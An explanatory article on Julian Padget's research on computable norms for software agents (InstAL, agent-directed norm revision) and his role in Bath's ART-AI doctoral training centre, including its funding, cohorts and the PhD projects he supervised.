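# Julian Padget's role in Bath's centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI

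## Padget's research on norms and institutions before 2019

Julian Padget is a computer scientist at the University of Bath who works on software agents and the rules that govern them. Padget also helps to run ART-AI, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, which trains PhD students at Bath in yearly cohorts. (UKRI is the UK's public research funder.)

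Padget worked on programming languages before turning to agents. According to ART-AI's *Our Staff* page, Padget started programming as a teenager, sending punch cards by post to Imperial College, then studied computer science at Leeds and took a PhD at Bath. Padget's early research was in symbolic computation, computer algebra, and parallel and distributed systems. *A Pure And Really Simple Initial Functional Algebraic Language*, by Fitch and Padget, describes a program for manipulating algebraic formulas, written in a restricted form of the language Lisp that allows no side effects. Padget, Nuyens and Bretthauer (1993) edited *An Overview of EuLisp*, on another dialect of Lisp.

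In the mid-1990s Padget's focus shifted to intelligent agents and "virtual institutions", meaning rule-governed settings in which programs deal with one another. IIIA-CSIC's *The Virtual FM* describes an early example from the field, an electronic fish market. Sellers deliver their fish at one desk and buyers register at another. An auctioneer calls prices in descending order until someone bids, and the parties settle up elsewhere. Each of these scenes has its own rules about who can do what, and what happens in one affects the next.

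### Governing agents from outside

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. In a multi-agent system, several agents, sometimes with people, act and affect one another. A norm is a rule about what an agent may, must or must not do, which the agent can break. In this research, an institution is a set of norms written so that a computer can track who may or must do what. In slides for a talk, *Representing and reasoning about policy for agent-based simulation*, Padget (2019) treated norms, policies, regulations and requirements as equivalent.

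In an open system, whoever runs the system often can't build good behaviour into the agents, because different people supply them and the operator can't read their code, let alone change it. The operator can still see what the agents do, and so can apply rules to their actions. In *Deontic Sensors* (2018), Padget, De Vos and Page also argued that when developers build norms into one agent platform, nobody can reuse them on another, and outsiders have no good way to check them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a framework for the safety of advanced AI, uses the same idea, drawing on two decades of research on normative multi-agent systems for the principle that institutions should work independently of how any single agent is built.

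Agents can break a norm, whereas a hard constraint makes the forbidden act impossible, an approach researchers in this field call "regimentation". A no-entry sign, unlike a locked door, lets a firefighter go in and answer for it later. In *Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2013) chose governance over regimentation to allow this kind of freedom. Their agents receive advice about the socially correct action and can ignore it at the risk of a sanction. A sanction comes too late when the harm is irreversible, but the Bath design allows for that case, since Padget and colleagues noted that a platform could use the same information to block an action outright. An agent that doesn't understand norms is a harder problem because it will disregard them.

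### How InstAL works

InstAL (Institutional Action Language) is the main tool to come out of this research. It is a small language for writing institutions, with software that computes what follows from them. It is joint work, and Owen Cliffe first described it in full in a Bath doctoral thesis, *Specifying and analysing institutions in multi agent systems* (2007), which Padget supervised with Marina De Vos, a Bath colleague. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) give the fullest later account in *InstAL*.

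The process starts with an observed event, which happens outside the institution. A rule may say that this event "counts as" an institutional event, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Shooting somebody, for example, is an observable event that can count as murder only in a society that defines murder. A rule can have conditions, so that a wedding ceremony counts as a civil marriage only if the couple have a licence. An event that no rule mentions has no effect on the institution.

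The institutional event then starts or ends facts. InstAL's authors call these facts "fluents", because they can change over time, and a fact that has started normally persists until something ends it. Some facts belong to the particular setting, such as the existence of a loan. Others are normative:

- A permission lets an event happen without a violation. InstAL has no separate notation for prohibition, so whatever lacks permission counts as prohibited.
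- A power lets an event have institutional effect. If someone without the power to marry people conducts a wedding, nobody ends up married, and no violation need follow.
- An obligation has three parts, written `obl(e, d, v)`: event `e` must happen before deadline `d`, or else violation `v` occurs. The deadline is itself an event, so no clock is necessary.

*Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011), which Padget co-authored, formally defines an institution as a tuple of five parts, `N = ⟨E, F, C, G, I⟩`.

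| Symbol | Meaning | Example from a loan agreement |
|---|---|---|
| `E` | Events: observed events, institutional actions and violations | `msg_borrow(bob)`, `borrow(bob)`, `nonpay(bob)` |
| `F` | Facts that can hold: powers, permissions, obligations and facts about the setting | `loan(bob)` |
| `C` | Consequence rules, which start and end facts | `borrow(bob)` starts `loan(bob)` |
| `G` | Generation rules, which make one event count as another | `msg_borrow(bob)` generates `borrow(bob)` |
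| `I` | Facts that hold when the institution begins | `pow(borrow(bob))` |

Both sets of rules depend on conditions. `X` is the set of all possible conditions on a state, and each condition lists which facts must be true and which must be false. The function `G: X × E → 2^E_norm` maps a condition and an event to a set of institutional events. `E_norm` is the part of `E` that contains institutional actions and violations, and `2^` before a set means all its subsets. The function `C: X × E → 2^F × 2^F` maps a condition and an event to two sets of facts, those that start and those that end.

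Given a current state `S` (the set of facts now true) and one observed event, the next state takes three steps to compute. The software first applies `G` over and over until no new institutional events appear. It then adds a violation for each event that lacked permission and for each obligation whose deadline has passed. Finally it applies `C` to all these events to find the facts that start and the facts that end, which gives

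`S′ = (S \ ended) ∪ started`

In words, the new state keeps every old fact that nothing has ended and adds the ones that have just started.

A compiler turns all of this into a program for an answer set solver. In answer set programming, a form of logic programming, the programmer states what a solution must satisfy and the solver finds every solution that fits. Rules have the form "`a` holds if `b` is known and `c` is not". If the designer supplies a complete sequence of observed events, there is exactly one answer, the history of states those events produce, and the time needed grows linearly with the sequence's length. If some events are missing, the solver has to try the possible ways of filling them in. The problem then becomes NP-complete, which in practice means the work can grow very rapidly.

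InstAL's original purpose was to check every possible encounter, which takes more computation than its later uses. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, argued that institutions will only be useful when designers can prove that a property holds in every possible encounter, as engineers do for safety-critical systems. The designer must fix the number of time steps in advance, so the solver can rule out a bad outcome only within that number of steps. InstAL later also told running agents about new obligations and answered their questions about whether a planned action would comply. These uses need only one step at a time or a short look ahead.

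### A loan that goes unpaid

The loan agreement in the table comes from another 2007 paper, *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions*, by Cliffe, De Vos and Padget. Its norm is that anyone who borrows money must repay it before leaving. At the start, every event is permitted, and Bob has the power to borrow but not to repay or leave, since there is nothing yet to repay or leave. The sequence below adds a second request for money to the paper's sequence, to show what happens when power is missing.

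| Observed event | Institutional events | Facts that start | Facts that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| `msg_borrow(bob)` | `borrow(bob)` | `loan(bob)`; powers to pay back and to leave; `obl(payback(bob), leave(bob), nonpay(bob))` | Power to borrow |
| `msg_borrow(bob)` | None, because Bob no longer has the power to borrow | None | None |
| `msg_leave(bob)` | `leave(bob)`, `nonpay(bob)` | None | The obligation; powers to pay back and to leave |

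Bob had both permission and power to leave, but leaving was the deadline for repayment, and he still had an obligation to repay when he left. The violation `nonpay(bob)` occurs in the same step. The fact `loan(bob)` remains true, and nothing more can be done about it within this institution.

Cliffe and colleagues therefore connected the loan agreement to a second institution that handles enforcement, much as civil law enforces a private contract. The violation now creates an obligation to apply a sanction, and a fine on Bob counts as repayment. They used the solver to search for histories in which a loan is made and never settled. With the loan agreement alone, it found one in which Bob borrows and leaves. With both institutions, it found none of the lengths searched. But the fine is still an observed event, so somebody has to impose it. Padget and colleagues stressed that the framework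 only tracks the social state and leaves participants to deal with violations.

### What the record gives accountability

A history like Bob's shows who broke which rule, when, and which earlier event put the rule in force. Padget's 2019 slides list human accountability and safer AI among the reasons for modelling policy, and they include a waste water example with a more informative record. A treatment plant commits the violation `illegalDischarge` if it releases water that is untreated or high in mercury, and a further fact, `illegalBecause`, records which of the two applied.

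This is a reason in the legal sense, meaning the ground on which the act was a breach, and not the agent's own reason for acting. Bob may have meant to cheat, forgotten, or run from a fire, but the history would be the same in each case if the observed events were the same. The name in a violation also doesn't determine whether the agent's developer or its operator should answer for it, unless the designer has written that into the institution.

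The record is also only as good as the rules. The enforcement example has an odd feature that shows this. In the published diagram of its states, fining Bob after he has left triggers `badGov`, the violation meant for a failure to apply the sanction in time, even though the fine has just been imposed. The fine counts as repayment, repayment dissolves the contract, and dissolution is the deadline for the sanction, so the sanction and its deadline arrive together and the rules register a breach. Computing the consequences brings such a flaw into the open, but a person still has to notice it and decide that it is one. (Corapi and colleagues used machine learning to propose repairs, working from a designer's examples of the intended outcome.)

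### Puppets and polite avatars

Most of the applications that Padget and colleagues listed in 2016 were simulations or design studies. One explored what level of fines and policing would be cost-effective, and another looked for conflicts between the laws of different jurisdictions. Two projects from 2015 show more clearly what it means for an agent to be free to break a norm.

Thompson, Padget and Battle (2015), in *Governing Narrative Events With Institutional Norms*, used institutional norms to keep a story coherent while leaving the characters some choice. They applied plot elements from Vladimir Propp's study of Russian folktales to Punch and Judy, the violent English seaside puppet show. In one scene, Joey the clown asks Punch to guard some sausages and leaves the stage. His exit counts as Propp's "absentation", which gives the crocodile permission to enter. Despite Joey's request,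 Punch is then obliged to eat the sausages or let the crocodile have them. In the prototype, the audience's cheers and boos alter each character's mood, which affects whether the character complies. A furious Punch attacks the crocodile and a depressed one walks off with the sausages, both in violation of the norms. The paper reports no trial with an audience, so whether this makes for better stories is an open question.

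Padget and Joanna Bryson supervised Jeehang Lee's doctoral thesis, *Norm Awareness for Virtual Characters Behaviour*, completed in 2015, which looked more closely at how agents respond to norms. Lee joined three components: an institution that determines which norms apply, an agent program called N-Jason that selects a response to them, and a character that acts in a virtual world such as Second Life. N-Jason compares norms with the agent's own goals by priority and deadline, so an urgent norm can displace a less pressing goal, or the reverse.

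Lee tested the design on politeness in three case studies: individuals finding their way past one another, groups forming and moving together on a guided tour, and an emergency evacuation. Lee measured whether behaviour suited the situation, for instance by how many collisions the characters avoided, and how reliable their decisions were, for instance by how quickly they responded to the most urgent and important norms. Both are reasonable tests of whether the design works. But Lee's aim in the thesis was to make characters behave more naturally, and response times and the number of collisions avoided are at best indirect evidence of how natural the characters look to a person watching.

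## How ART-AI was founded and organised, and Padget's place in it

By 2019 Padget had worked for more than twenty years on rules for software agents. That year Bath opened ART-AI, a centre whose name describes much of the same subject. The University of Bath (2019) announced it on 21 February as one of 16 new UK centres for doctoral training in AI, which fund students in yearly groups rather than individually. Bath aimed to recruit at least 60 students and had more than 30 partners, including Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England.

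UKRI put £100 million into the 16 centres, universities added £23 million, and partners contributed £78 million in cash or in kind. ART-AI (2020) reported with its first annual review that it received £6.9 million of the UKRI money. That is slightly more than an equal share and comes to £115,000 for each of the 60 planned students. ART-AI's *Economic and Societal Impact* gives the grant number as EP/S023437/1. The centre started in April 2019, and its first students arrived in September.

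UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* names Eamonn O'Neill, the head of Bath's computer science department, as the centre's leader. The 2019 announcement quotes O'Neill as director and doesn't mention Padget. Neither document lists the grant's investigators or who wrote the bid. Padget may have helped with the bid, but there is no good basis for calling Padget a founder. By November 2020, Padget was one of the centre's six theme leads, according to the University of Bath's *Programmes Handbook 2020-21* (2020).

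### Training "specialists with perspectives"

The centre hopes to produce what O'Neill calls "specialists with perspectives", experts in their own discipline who also understand the wider issues that AI raises. The University argued in 2019 that AI affects so many fields that whoever decides how or whether to use it needs training in its applications and consequences as well as the technology. The centre therefore recruits AI specialists, engineers, social scientists and policy experts. The AI specialists learn more about applications and ethics, the engineers learn what AI can do and what it requires, and the social scientists learn enough about the technology to advise governments and regulators.

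The degree takes four years. The first is a taught master's year (an MRes), in which students take specialist courses in their home discipline and introductory courses in the other two. An engineer could take "Robotics software" alongside "Machine learning" and "AI as a social and political practice". ART-AI also requires four units of everyone:

- Humans and intelligent machines
- AI challenge
- Interdisciplinary research preparation
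- Interdisciplinary thesis formulation report

In the AI challenge, students from different disciplines work in groups on a problem that the centre has devised with outside partners. The thesis formulation report sets out a plan for the PhD. Under the 2020 rules, a student needed an average of 60% in the taught courses and then at least 60% for this report to go on to the PhD, so a student who ignored the other disciplines could have missed out on it. A student who passed the courses but got between 40% and 60% for the report left with the master's degree.

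The requirement is looser after the first year. PhD students attend workshops and short courses on responsible innovation and public engagement, but the handbook's criteria for the doctorate are mostly the usual ones, such as an original contribution to knowledge and work worth publishing. A thesis must also show understanding of its scientific, engineering, commercial and social contexts "as appropriate to the subject". No criterion requires the thesis to be about accountability, responsibility or transparency.

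Some outside partners host placements. ART-AI (2022) reported that six of the nine students in the first cohort had been on one, despite the pandemic. At ART-AI's *AI Challenge Day 2026* (2026), industry experts presented problems and led table discussions, which each group then summarised for the whole room. Malcolm Brown, the Church of England's Director of Faith and Public Life until January 2025, sits on the centre's advisory board and teaches ethics to Bath's postgraduate AI students.

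The supervisors also come from many departments, and their fields include politics, management, engineering and computer science. Padget is one of the 57 supervisors ART-AI lists, counting those on its management team.

### What the three words mean

The 2020 handbook comes closest to defining the words in the centre's name. It describes the centre's focus as how to make AI more transparent, how to use it responsibly and ethically, and who should be accountable "when things go differently than planned". ART-AI gives more detail about transparency in a research theme on making systems open to inspection and intelligible to different kinds of people.

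These descriptions explain what the centre studies, but not how to tell whether a particular system qualifies. They also differ on who or what should be accountable. In the handbook, accountability is about which people should answer for a failure, while the transparency theme includes making AI systems themselves "accountable". The difference matters for research like Padget's because an InstAL history makes a system easier to inspect but doesn't by itself settle who should answer for a breach.

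### Who runs the centre

O'Neill directs the centre, and Marina De Vos, Padget's long-standing collaborator on InstAL, directs the training. Brent Kiernan has managed the centre since it began. The other members of the management team are the six theme leads.

| Theme | Lead | Lead's own research |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Public Policy | Emma Carmel | Governance, migration and the digital state |
| Impact of AI on the Economy and Society | Charles Larkin | Public policy, economic history and cryptocurrencies |
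| Autonomous Systems and Robotics | Ben Metcalfe | Neural interfaces and biomedical engineering |
| Machine Learning | Özgür Şimşek | Reinforcement learning and bounded rationality |
| Partnerships and International Relations | Alan Hunter | Sonar and marine robotics |
| Innovations in AI technologies | Julian Padget | Agents, norms and policy modelling |

Carmel, Hunter, Padget and Şimşek were already theme leads in November 2020. The other two then were Hugh Lauder and Peter Wilson. Larkin and Metcalfe have joined since.

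The handbook sets out the duties of the director of studies, personal tutors, lecturers and the centre manager, but not those of theme leads. It describes theme leads as joining O'Neill and De Vos in leading the centre. The work may differ between posts, since Hunter's covers relations with partners and most of the others cover areas of research. Padget's title alone doesn't show whether the post involves choosing students, planning courses or steering research.

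De Vos's role is much clearer. As director of studies in 2020, De Vos was responsible for the curriculum, assessment and student support in the taught year. Two of the eight academics on the management team come from the same line of research on norms, and of the two, only De Vos has documented control over what students learn.

One of the centre's research themes, "Innovation in Data-Driven & Classical AI", may indicate what Padget's post covers. It concerns which innovations would give human work support that is "policy-driven, explainable and auditable". (Classical AI here means systems built on explicit rules and logic.) The theme's name is close to Padget's title, and its subject fits Padget's research on computable rules well. But ART-AI doesn't match its research themes to its theme leads, so the connection is only a reasonable guess.

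Padget has also led at least one small project connected with the centre. He was principal investigator of a project in July and August 2025 for a Vienna meeting of a working group of CEN, a European standards body, according to the University of Bath's research portal (*EPSRC*, 2025). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project, and the portal lists ART-AI as one of the units involved.

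An Independent Advisory Board monitors the centre's performance. Husna Siddiqi of the accounting firm KPMG chairs it, and its members include people from the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the engineering association IEEE. The 2020 handbook also mentions a Strategic Partnership Board.

### Student numbers and funding

ART-AI's *Our Students* lists 74 students in seven cohorts. The topics in the table are examples.

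| Starting year | Students listed | Two of their topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | AI governance; finding unexploded ordnance with sonar |
| 2020 | 14 | Control of artificial arms; better sleep for adults |
| 2021 | 16 | Algorithmic auditing; design of chemical reactions |
| 2022 | 8 | Interpreting reinforcement learning; weather prediction |
| 2023 | 13 | Accountable logistics; oxygen transport in the body |
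| 2024 | 6 | Incentives of AI agents; low-power marine robots |
| 2025 | 7 | Interpretable video models; motion sickness |

The first five cohorts total 61 students, one more than the centre's target of 60. A recruitment call, *PhD positions in Bath (UK)* (2019), had promised at least 10 funded places a year for five years, but the 2022 cohort had fewer than 10 students. The list isn't an exact record of who started. ART-AI (2021) reported 18 students in the third cohort, chosen from more than 250 applications, but the list now has 16. The list also has 10 students in the first cohort, although the centre counted nine in 2022.

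ART-AI (2023) described the 2023 intake as the last of the five that UKRI funded, and a year later O'Neill called it "our final cohort". Yet 13 more students have since joined in two further cohorts. The centre still describes itself as UKRI-funded, but O'Neill doesn't explain in published remarks on the annual reports who pays for the new students. The centre now takes in about half as many students a year as it did under the original grant.

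### Does the breadth help?

Only six of the 74 topics contain "accountable", "responsible" or "transparent", from the centre's title, or a close relative such as "transparency". About 20 either contain one of these words or mention explanation, interpretability, fairness, ethics, regulation, auditing, alignment or the harms of a system. Most of the others apply machine learning to a problem in science, medicine or engineering, or try to improve machine learning itself.

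Titles are a crude measure, since a student who teaches delivery drones to avoid collisions is working on safety whether or not the title mentions it. Even so, some of the centre's published work has little to do with accountable, responsible or transparent AI. Its list of publications includes a 2026 paper on how the brains of pet cats age and another on a reaction of allylic ethers, a class of organic compounds. It also includes papers on AI governance under the second Trump administration and on how to apply the EU's AI Act. Padget and the ART-AI student Elena Safrygina are listed as co-authors of a 2024 study of kidney cancer.

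ART-AI presents this range as a strength. It says that it "draws together a wide range of topics", from algorithms to ethics and from robot safety to public policy, and argues that every field which uses AI needs people who can judge how to use it well. That is a good argument for a training programme. A chemist who has spent a year working with engineers and social scientists may go on to a laboratory where nobody else has had that training, and could do more good there than another AI ethics specialist would among ethicists. The argument is weaker for a research centre, because perhaps only a third of the 74 projects are about accountable, responsible and transparent AI.

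The argument also depends on the first year having a lasting effect, because students can spend the next three years on a fairly conventional thesis. O'Neill was "confident" that graduates would argue for responsible AI in their careers (ART-AI, 2024). This is a hope, and testing it would require comparing what the graduates go on to do with what similar students do after an ordinary PhD.

There are now enough graduates to begin such a comparison. The first students submitted their theses in the 2023–24 academic year, and Elsa Zhong was the first to graduate. In 2026 ART-AI congratulated 11 students who had recently earned PhDs, three from the first cohort and four from each of the next two. People named in its other announcements, including a report of a graduation ceremony and an earlier list of new doctors, bring the total to at least 17. ART-AI (2025) described its graduates as having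 successful careers in both industry and academia, as one would expect of people with an AI doctorate from any good department.

The centre remained active through 2026. In its *News & Insights*, ART-AI announced its 2025–26 annual report, an October workshop on AI and sustainability, and a two-day event in November on AI, ethics and faith at Lambeth Palace.

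## The doctoral projects Padget supervised

Padget supervised at least three of the 74 students on ART-AI's list: Deborah Morgan, Tory Frame and Elena Safrygina. Of their projects, only Morgan's is about how to govern AI. The doctoral thesis closest to Padget's own research came from outside the centre. Andreasa Morris Martin, who isn't on ART-AI's list, wrote it for a PhD at Bath supervised by De Vos and Padget.

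| Student | Subject | Supervisors | Date of PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deborah Morgan (ART-AI) | Regulatory sandboxes for AI | Hugh Lauder, Julian Padget | None announced |
| Andreasa Morris Martin | Norms that agents can get changed | Marina De Vos, Julian Padget | June 2024 |
| Tory Frame (ART-AI) | Better sleep with AI | Julian Padget, George Stothart, Elizabeth Coulthard | June 2025 |
| Elena Safrygina (ART-AI) | Images of proteins in cancer | Banafshé Larijani, Julian Padget, Jonathan Du Bois | January 2026 |

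Padget may have supervised other projects, since the list doesn't name supervisors. A topic close to Padget's research isn't enough to show that Padget supervised the project. For example, Gulnoor Zahra's project on algorithmic auditing is about how to hold AI systems to account, but its supervisors are Iulia Cioroianu and De Vos, according to ART-AI's *Syeda Gulnoor Zahra*.

### Regulatory sandboxes for AI

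In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, and the regulator may waive some of its rules for the trial. Plato-Shinar and Godwin explain in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes* that the method matured in finance before regulators took it up for AI. Suppose a lender wants to use AI to advise people on mortgages. In a sandbox it might advise a few hundred customers while the regulator watches the results, explains how the existing rules apply and relaxes one that doesn't fit. Afterwards the lender either offers the product under the ordinary rules or drops it. The trial also lets the regulator see how the technology behaves before most people have to rely on it.

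Morgan's project examines what part sandboxes can play in regulating AI. Morgan calls them "anticipatory" instruments because they may help regulators to spot risks early. ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan* describes a comparative design, which would isolate the features that cause a scheme's effects, consider the influence of the regulatory system around it, and test the analysis through empirical research.

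Comparing sandboxes makes sense because a single success is hard to interpret. It may be due to the sandbox's design, a capable regulator or unusually cooperative firms. After a research trip to the United States in spring 2022, Morgan described a plan to compare sandboxes in the financial and data sectors in *Deborah Morgan in the United States*. The two sectors make a useful comparison because a financial regulator licenses the firms it supervises, while a data regulator deals with organisations of every kind. Morgan took a key part of the theory from Kathleen Thelen, a political scientist at MIT who studies how institutions change, often gradually, as people add new rules to old ones. Morgan met Thelen on the trip and presented the research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

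The project's main publication so far is a two-page extended abstract for a 2023 conference on AI, ethics and society. Morgan called it "a good summary of my work so far" in ART-AI's *Deborah Morgan accepted into the PhD programme*. Two pages leave little room for results, and ART-AI lists no fuller paper on the comparison. Morgan has also co-written papers on other subjects, including AI in government and doctors' views of generative AI. Padget did not co-write any of the papers by Morgan that ART-AI lists from 2023 onwards.

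Morgan doesn't appear to have finished the thesis. Morgan's student page, unlike Frame's and Safrygina's, gives no graduation date, and Morgan wasn't among the graduates and alumni ART-AI named in 2026.

Critics of sandboxes worry that a regulator who works closely with a few firms, and wants the scheme to succeed, will come to share their views. They also doubt that the lessons generalise, because the firms volunteered, the regulator selected them, and they knew they were being watched. The evidence gives critics some support. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2025) found signs that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part, but no evidence of how they affect regulation more broadly or whether anyone else benefits.

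Supporters reply that good design can reduce these risks. The argument became more pressing in Britain in October 2025, when the government announced plans for an AI Growth Lab, a set of sandboxes in which firms could pilot AI in real-world conditions (A&O Shearman, *UK DSIT plans to establish a new AI Growth Lab*, 2025). Responsible AI UK responded that a sandbox run by several regulators can assess a product as a whole and stop firms from shopping around for the most lenient regulator. A firm would presumably also find it harder to win over several regulators than one. But Responsible AI UK also warned that a poorly designed scheme could cost more than it is worth, and that the government's proposal gave the people affected no meaningful role.

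The supporters' reply is reasonable, but they assume somebody knows which designs work. Finding out takes the kind of comparison Morgan proposed, which has no full results so far.

### Agents that ask for new rules

Morris Martin worked on a similar problem in software, asking how experience under a set of rules can lead to better rules. When circumstances change, the designer of an institution written in InstAL normally has to read long logs, notice what is going wrong and rewrite the norms by hand. Other researchers had automated parts of this, but mostly to serve the goals of the whole system, even when a new norm stopped individual agents from reaching their own goals. In Morris Martin's *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems* (2024), the agents themselves start the revision.

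The "emergence" in the title usually refers to unwritten norms. Agents copy one another, and researchers say a norm has emerged once a certain share of the agents follow it. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) proposed a four-stage version for explicit norms. Agents create a norm, spread it, adopt it and finally follow it widely enough for it to count as having emerged. (Morris Martin's papers hyphenate the surname.)

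The software deals with the first stage, creation. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, explain how it works. Padget is the third of the paper's four authors, and the fourth, Oliver Ray of the University of Bristol, developed the learning system that it uses. A revision goes through six steps:

1. An agent takes an action and finds itself in a situation it tries to avoid, such as a violation. It undoes the action and reports what it did, what happened, what it expected and why.
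2. The report goes to a "synthesiser", a special agent that looks after some of the ordinary agents. The synthesiser discards complaints that a change of norms can't or shouldn't resolve.
3. For the others, the synthesiser assembles a short history of at most seven states: the one in which the agent acted and up to three on either side. The history covers only the synthesiser's own agents, so it may have gaps.
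4. The learning system, XHAIL, searches for a change to the norms that would have given the agent the result it expected.
5. The other synthesisers vote. Each checks whether its own agents could complete the same action under the proposed norms, and a majority must approve.
6. An agent called the Oracle compares the proposal with a list of changes that it will never accept. If the proposal passes, the new institution replaces the old one while the system keeps running.

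XHAIL uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that works on logical rules instead of numbers. It starts with a set of rules and some examples of what should and shouldn't follow from them, then looks for changes that make the rules fit the examples. Its output is a rule that a person can read and inspect. Morris Martin's system builds its examples automatically from the agents' reports and writes the repair back into InstAL. The earlier method of Corapi and colleagues depended on a designer's examples.

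### One rule, before and after

The team tested the system in a simulated building, loosely following a scenario by the computer scientist Marek Sergot. Agents try to visit every room, and each room has a maximum capacity. Agents can still enter a full room, but doing so puts the room in violation. In one test, the original rule was:

`capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y)`

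Location `L` is in violation when the number of people in it, `X`, exceeds its maximum, `Y`. This use of InstAL differs slightly from the unpaid loan example, where the violation was an event. Here the violation is a fact that holds only while its conditions do, so it disappears when enough people leave.

The researchers wanted the agents to be able to exceed the limit during a meeting, but left this out of the rule. Agents who entered a full room saw the violation, left and complained. XHAIL then proposed:

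`capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y), bigger(X,Y), not meeting(L)`

The limit now applies only when there is no meeting in the room. After the change, the stuck agents could finish their visits.

De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, shows what happens inside XHAIL with a simpler rule, which puts an agent in violation for being the only one in a room:

`earlyBirdViol(P,L) when occupancy(L,X), equal(X,1), in_room(P,L)`

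Before the search, the software marks each of the three conditions as one that XHAIL may delete and adds a place for exceptions. It also turns the agent's complaint into an example in which the violation should not hold at that moment. In De Vos's example, XHAIL returns an exception with no conditions. Such an exception always applies, so the rule can never take effect, and the software deletes the rule.

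### How well the revisions worked

The first three of the four tests each needed a single repair, and the fourth needed two in one revision. Together they covered the four basic kinds of repair: adding a rule, deleting a rule, adding a condition and removing a condition. Each simulation had eight ordinary agents, two synthesisers and two rooms, and the team ran each test eight times.

| Flaw in the norms | Repair | Successful runs out of 8 |
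|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation | Delete the rule | 6 |
| Nothing records that an agent is in a room after it enters | Add the missing rule | 5 |
| The capacity limit applies even during a meeting | Add an exception | 8 |
| The early-arrival rule is back, and another rule has an impossible condition | Delete the rule and remove the condition | 8 |

The system found the right repair in 27 of the 32 runs. In two of the others, XHAIL couldn't find a solution, and in three the researchers had to stop the simulation because some searches never finished. They traced these failures to the synthesisers' partial view. To work out an action's effect, a synthesiser needs a record of the state just after it. If the next agent to act belongs to a different synthesiser, that state is missing from the history.

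The team had also tried giving the synthesisers complete information. This made XHAIL considerably slower, because most of the extra facts were irrelevant to the complaint. Partial information mostly gave the same results. A failed revision also matters less in a running system than in a one-off repair, since another agent will probably meet the same problem and report it again.

These are good results for a proof of concept, and the team published its code and experimental records. But the tests were easy in some important ways. The researchers planted each flaw and knew the right repair in advance. They also marked by hand which rules XHAIL could change and kept the number of agents small, because the search becomes very slow when there are too many possibilities. The results show that the method can recover a known answer in a small institution, but not whether it would find good answers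 in a large one where nobody knows the right repair.

A harder problem is that the agents can't tell a bad rule from an inconvenient one. They always follow the norms, and whenever they meet a violation they assume the norms are at fault. Morris-Martin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say they don't hold it. The vote doesn't correct it, because each synthesiser checks only whether its own agents could complete the action. If the capacity limit were there for fire safety, every agent trying to enter a full room would still have a reason to complain about it, and no one in the vote would represent the people the limit protects.

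The system therefore relies heavily on the Oracle. In the capacity test, XHAIL sometimes had too few examples to find the exception and proposed deleting the limit. The Oracle could reject this only because its list of unacceptable changes covered the case. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a human, a team, a learning agent or a higher-level institution could take responsibility for such restrictions on changes in future. Whoever does so will decide how far the agents can rewrite their own rules, and would be an obvious party to question when a revision causes harm.

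### Ostrom's principles

Morris Martin relates the design to the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom set out eight principles shared by communities that had long managed such resources successfully. Morris Martin claims a link to two of them: people should take part in making the rules that govern them, and the rules should suit local conditions.

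The link to local conditions is convincing. The meeting exception came from what agents experienced in those particular rooms, and a designer working from a general idea of buildings could easily have missed it. Participation is more limited. An agent's only part in a revision is to start it by reporting that something didn't go as expected. A synthesiser and XHAIL then draft the revision, other synthesisers vote on it and the Oracle has a veto. In the villages Ostrom studied, by contrast, people could argue with their neighbours about a proposed rule and had to live with the result.

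The division of labour between agents and synthesisers means that even a very simple agent can have some influence. In some earlier systems, each agent drafted its own norm and all of them voted, so every agent had to be able to write norms. The next step planned in the 2023 paper was to try agents that choose whether to follow norms and learn from experience, which would be a much better test of self-government. Self-governance was still listed as future work when De Vos presented the research at a workshop in November 2025, with acknowledgements to Morris Martin and Padget.

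### Sleep and cancer imaging

Frame and Safrygina worked on health, and Padget published with both. According to ART-AI's *Tory Frame*, people who sleep badly but don't have insomnia are usually given a list of at least 15 practices, such as exercising and limiting caffeine. The list gives little indication of which would help a particular person most. Frame built a system that collects data from wearable devices and a daily diary, estimates how sensitive someone's sleep is to each of 16 factors, and recommends changes. The user picks up to three goals and gets daily feedback.

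The recommendations combine rules from sleep research with machine learning, which fits the interest in "fusing symbolic and statistical AI" listed on Padget's University of Bath profile. Frame also looked at when users should trust the advice. A display called the Leap of Faith matrix shows users whether the system's models agree, so they know when they have some reason to trust a recommendation and when following it means taking a chance.

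Frame reported in *Improving healthy adult sleep with AI* (2025) that average sleep rose by 24 minutes a night (95% confidence interval 12 to 36 minutes) in a three-month pilot with ten healthy adults. Deep sleep rose by 8 minutes, but the interval ran from a loss of 3 minutes to a gain of 18, so there may have been no real improvement. According to an earlier summary of the pilot by Frame, Padget and colleagues, *Improving mid life healthy adult TST and SWS* (2024), only eight of the ten participants provided good enough data, and six chose to complete an intervention. The summary compares their sleep with their own earlier sleep and mentions no control group. In the thesis, Frame therefore leaves the question of cause to future work.

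Frame's job since the PhD has been closer to AI governance than the thesis was. In October 2025, Frame was a senior director at the Competition and Markets Authority who led teams that monitor the frontier of AI and apply AI inside the regulator, according to ART-AI (2025).

Safrygina's project was about measuring what proteins do in tumours. In the most common type of kidney cancer, the protein HIF2α can pair with another protein, HIF1β, and the drug belzutifan works by preventing this. About half of the patients in one group respond to the drug. A test for the amount of HIF2α in a tumour doesn't measure how much of it has paired with HIF1β, which may be what matters for treatment.

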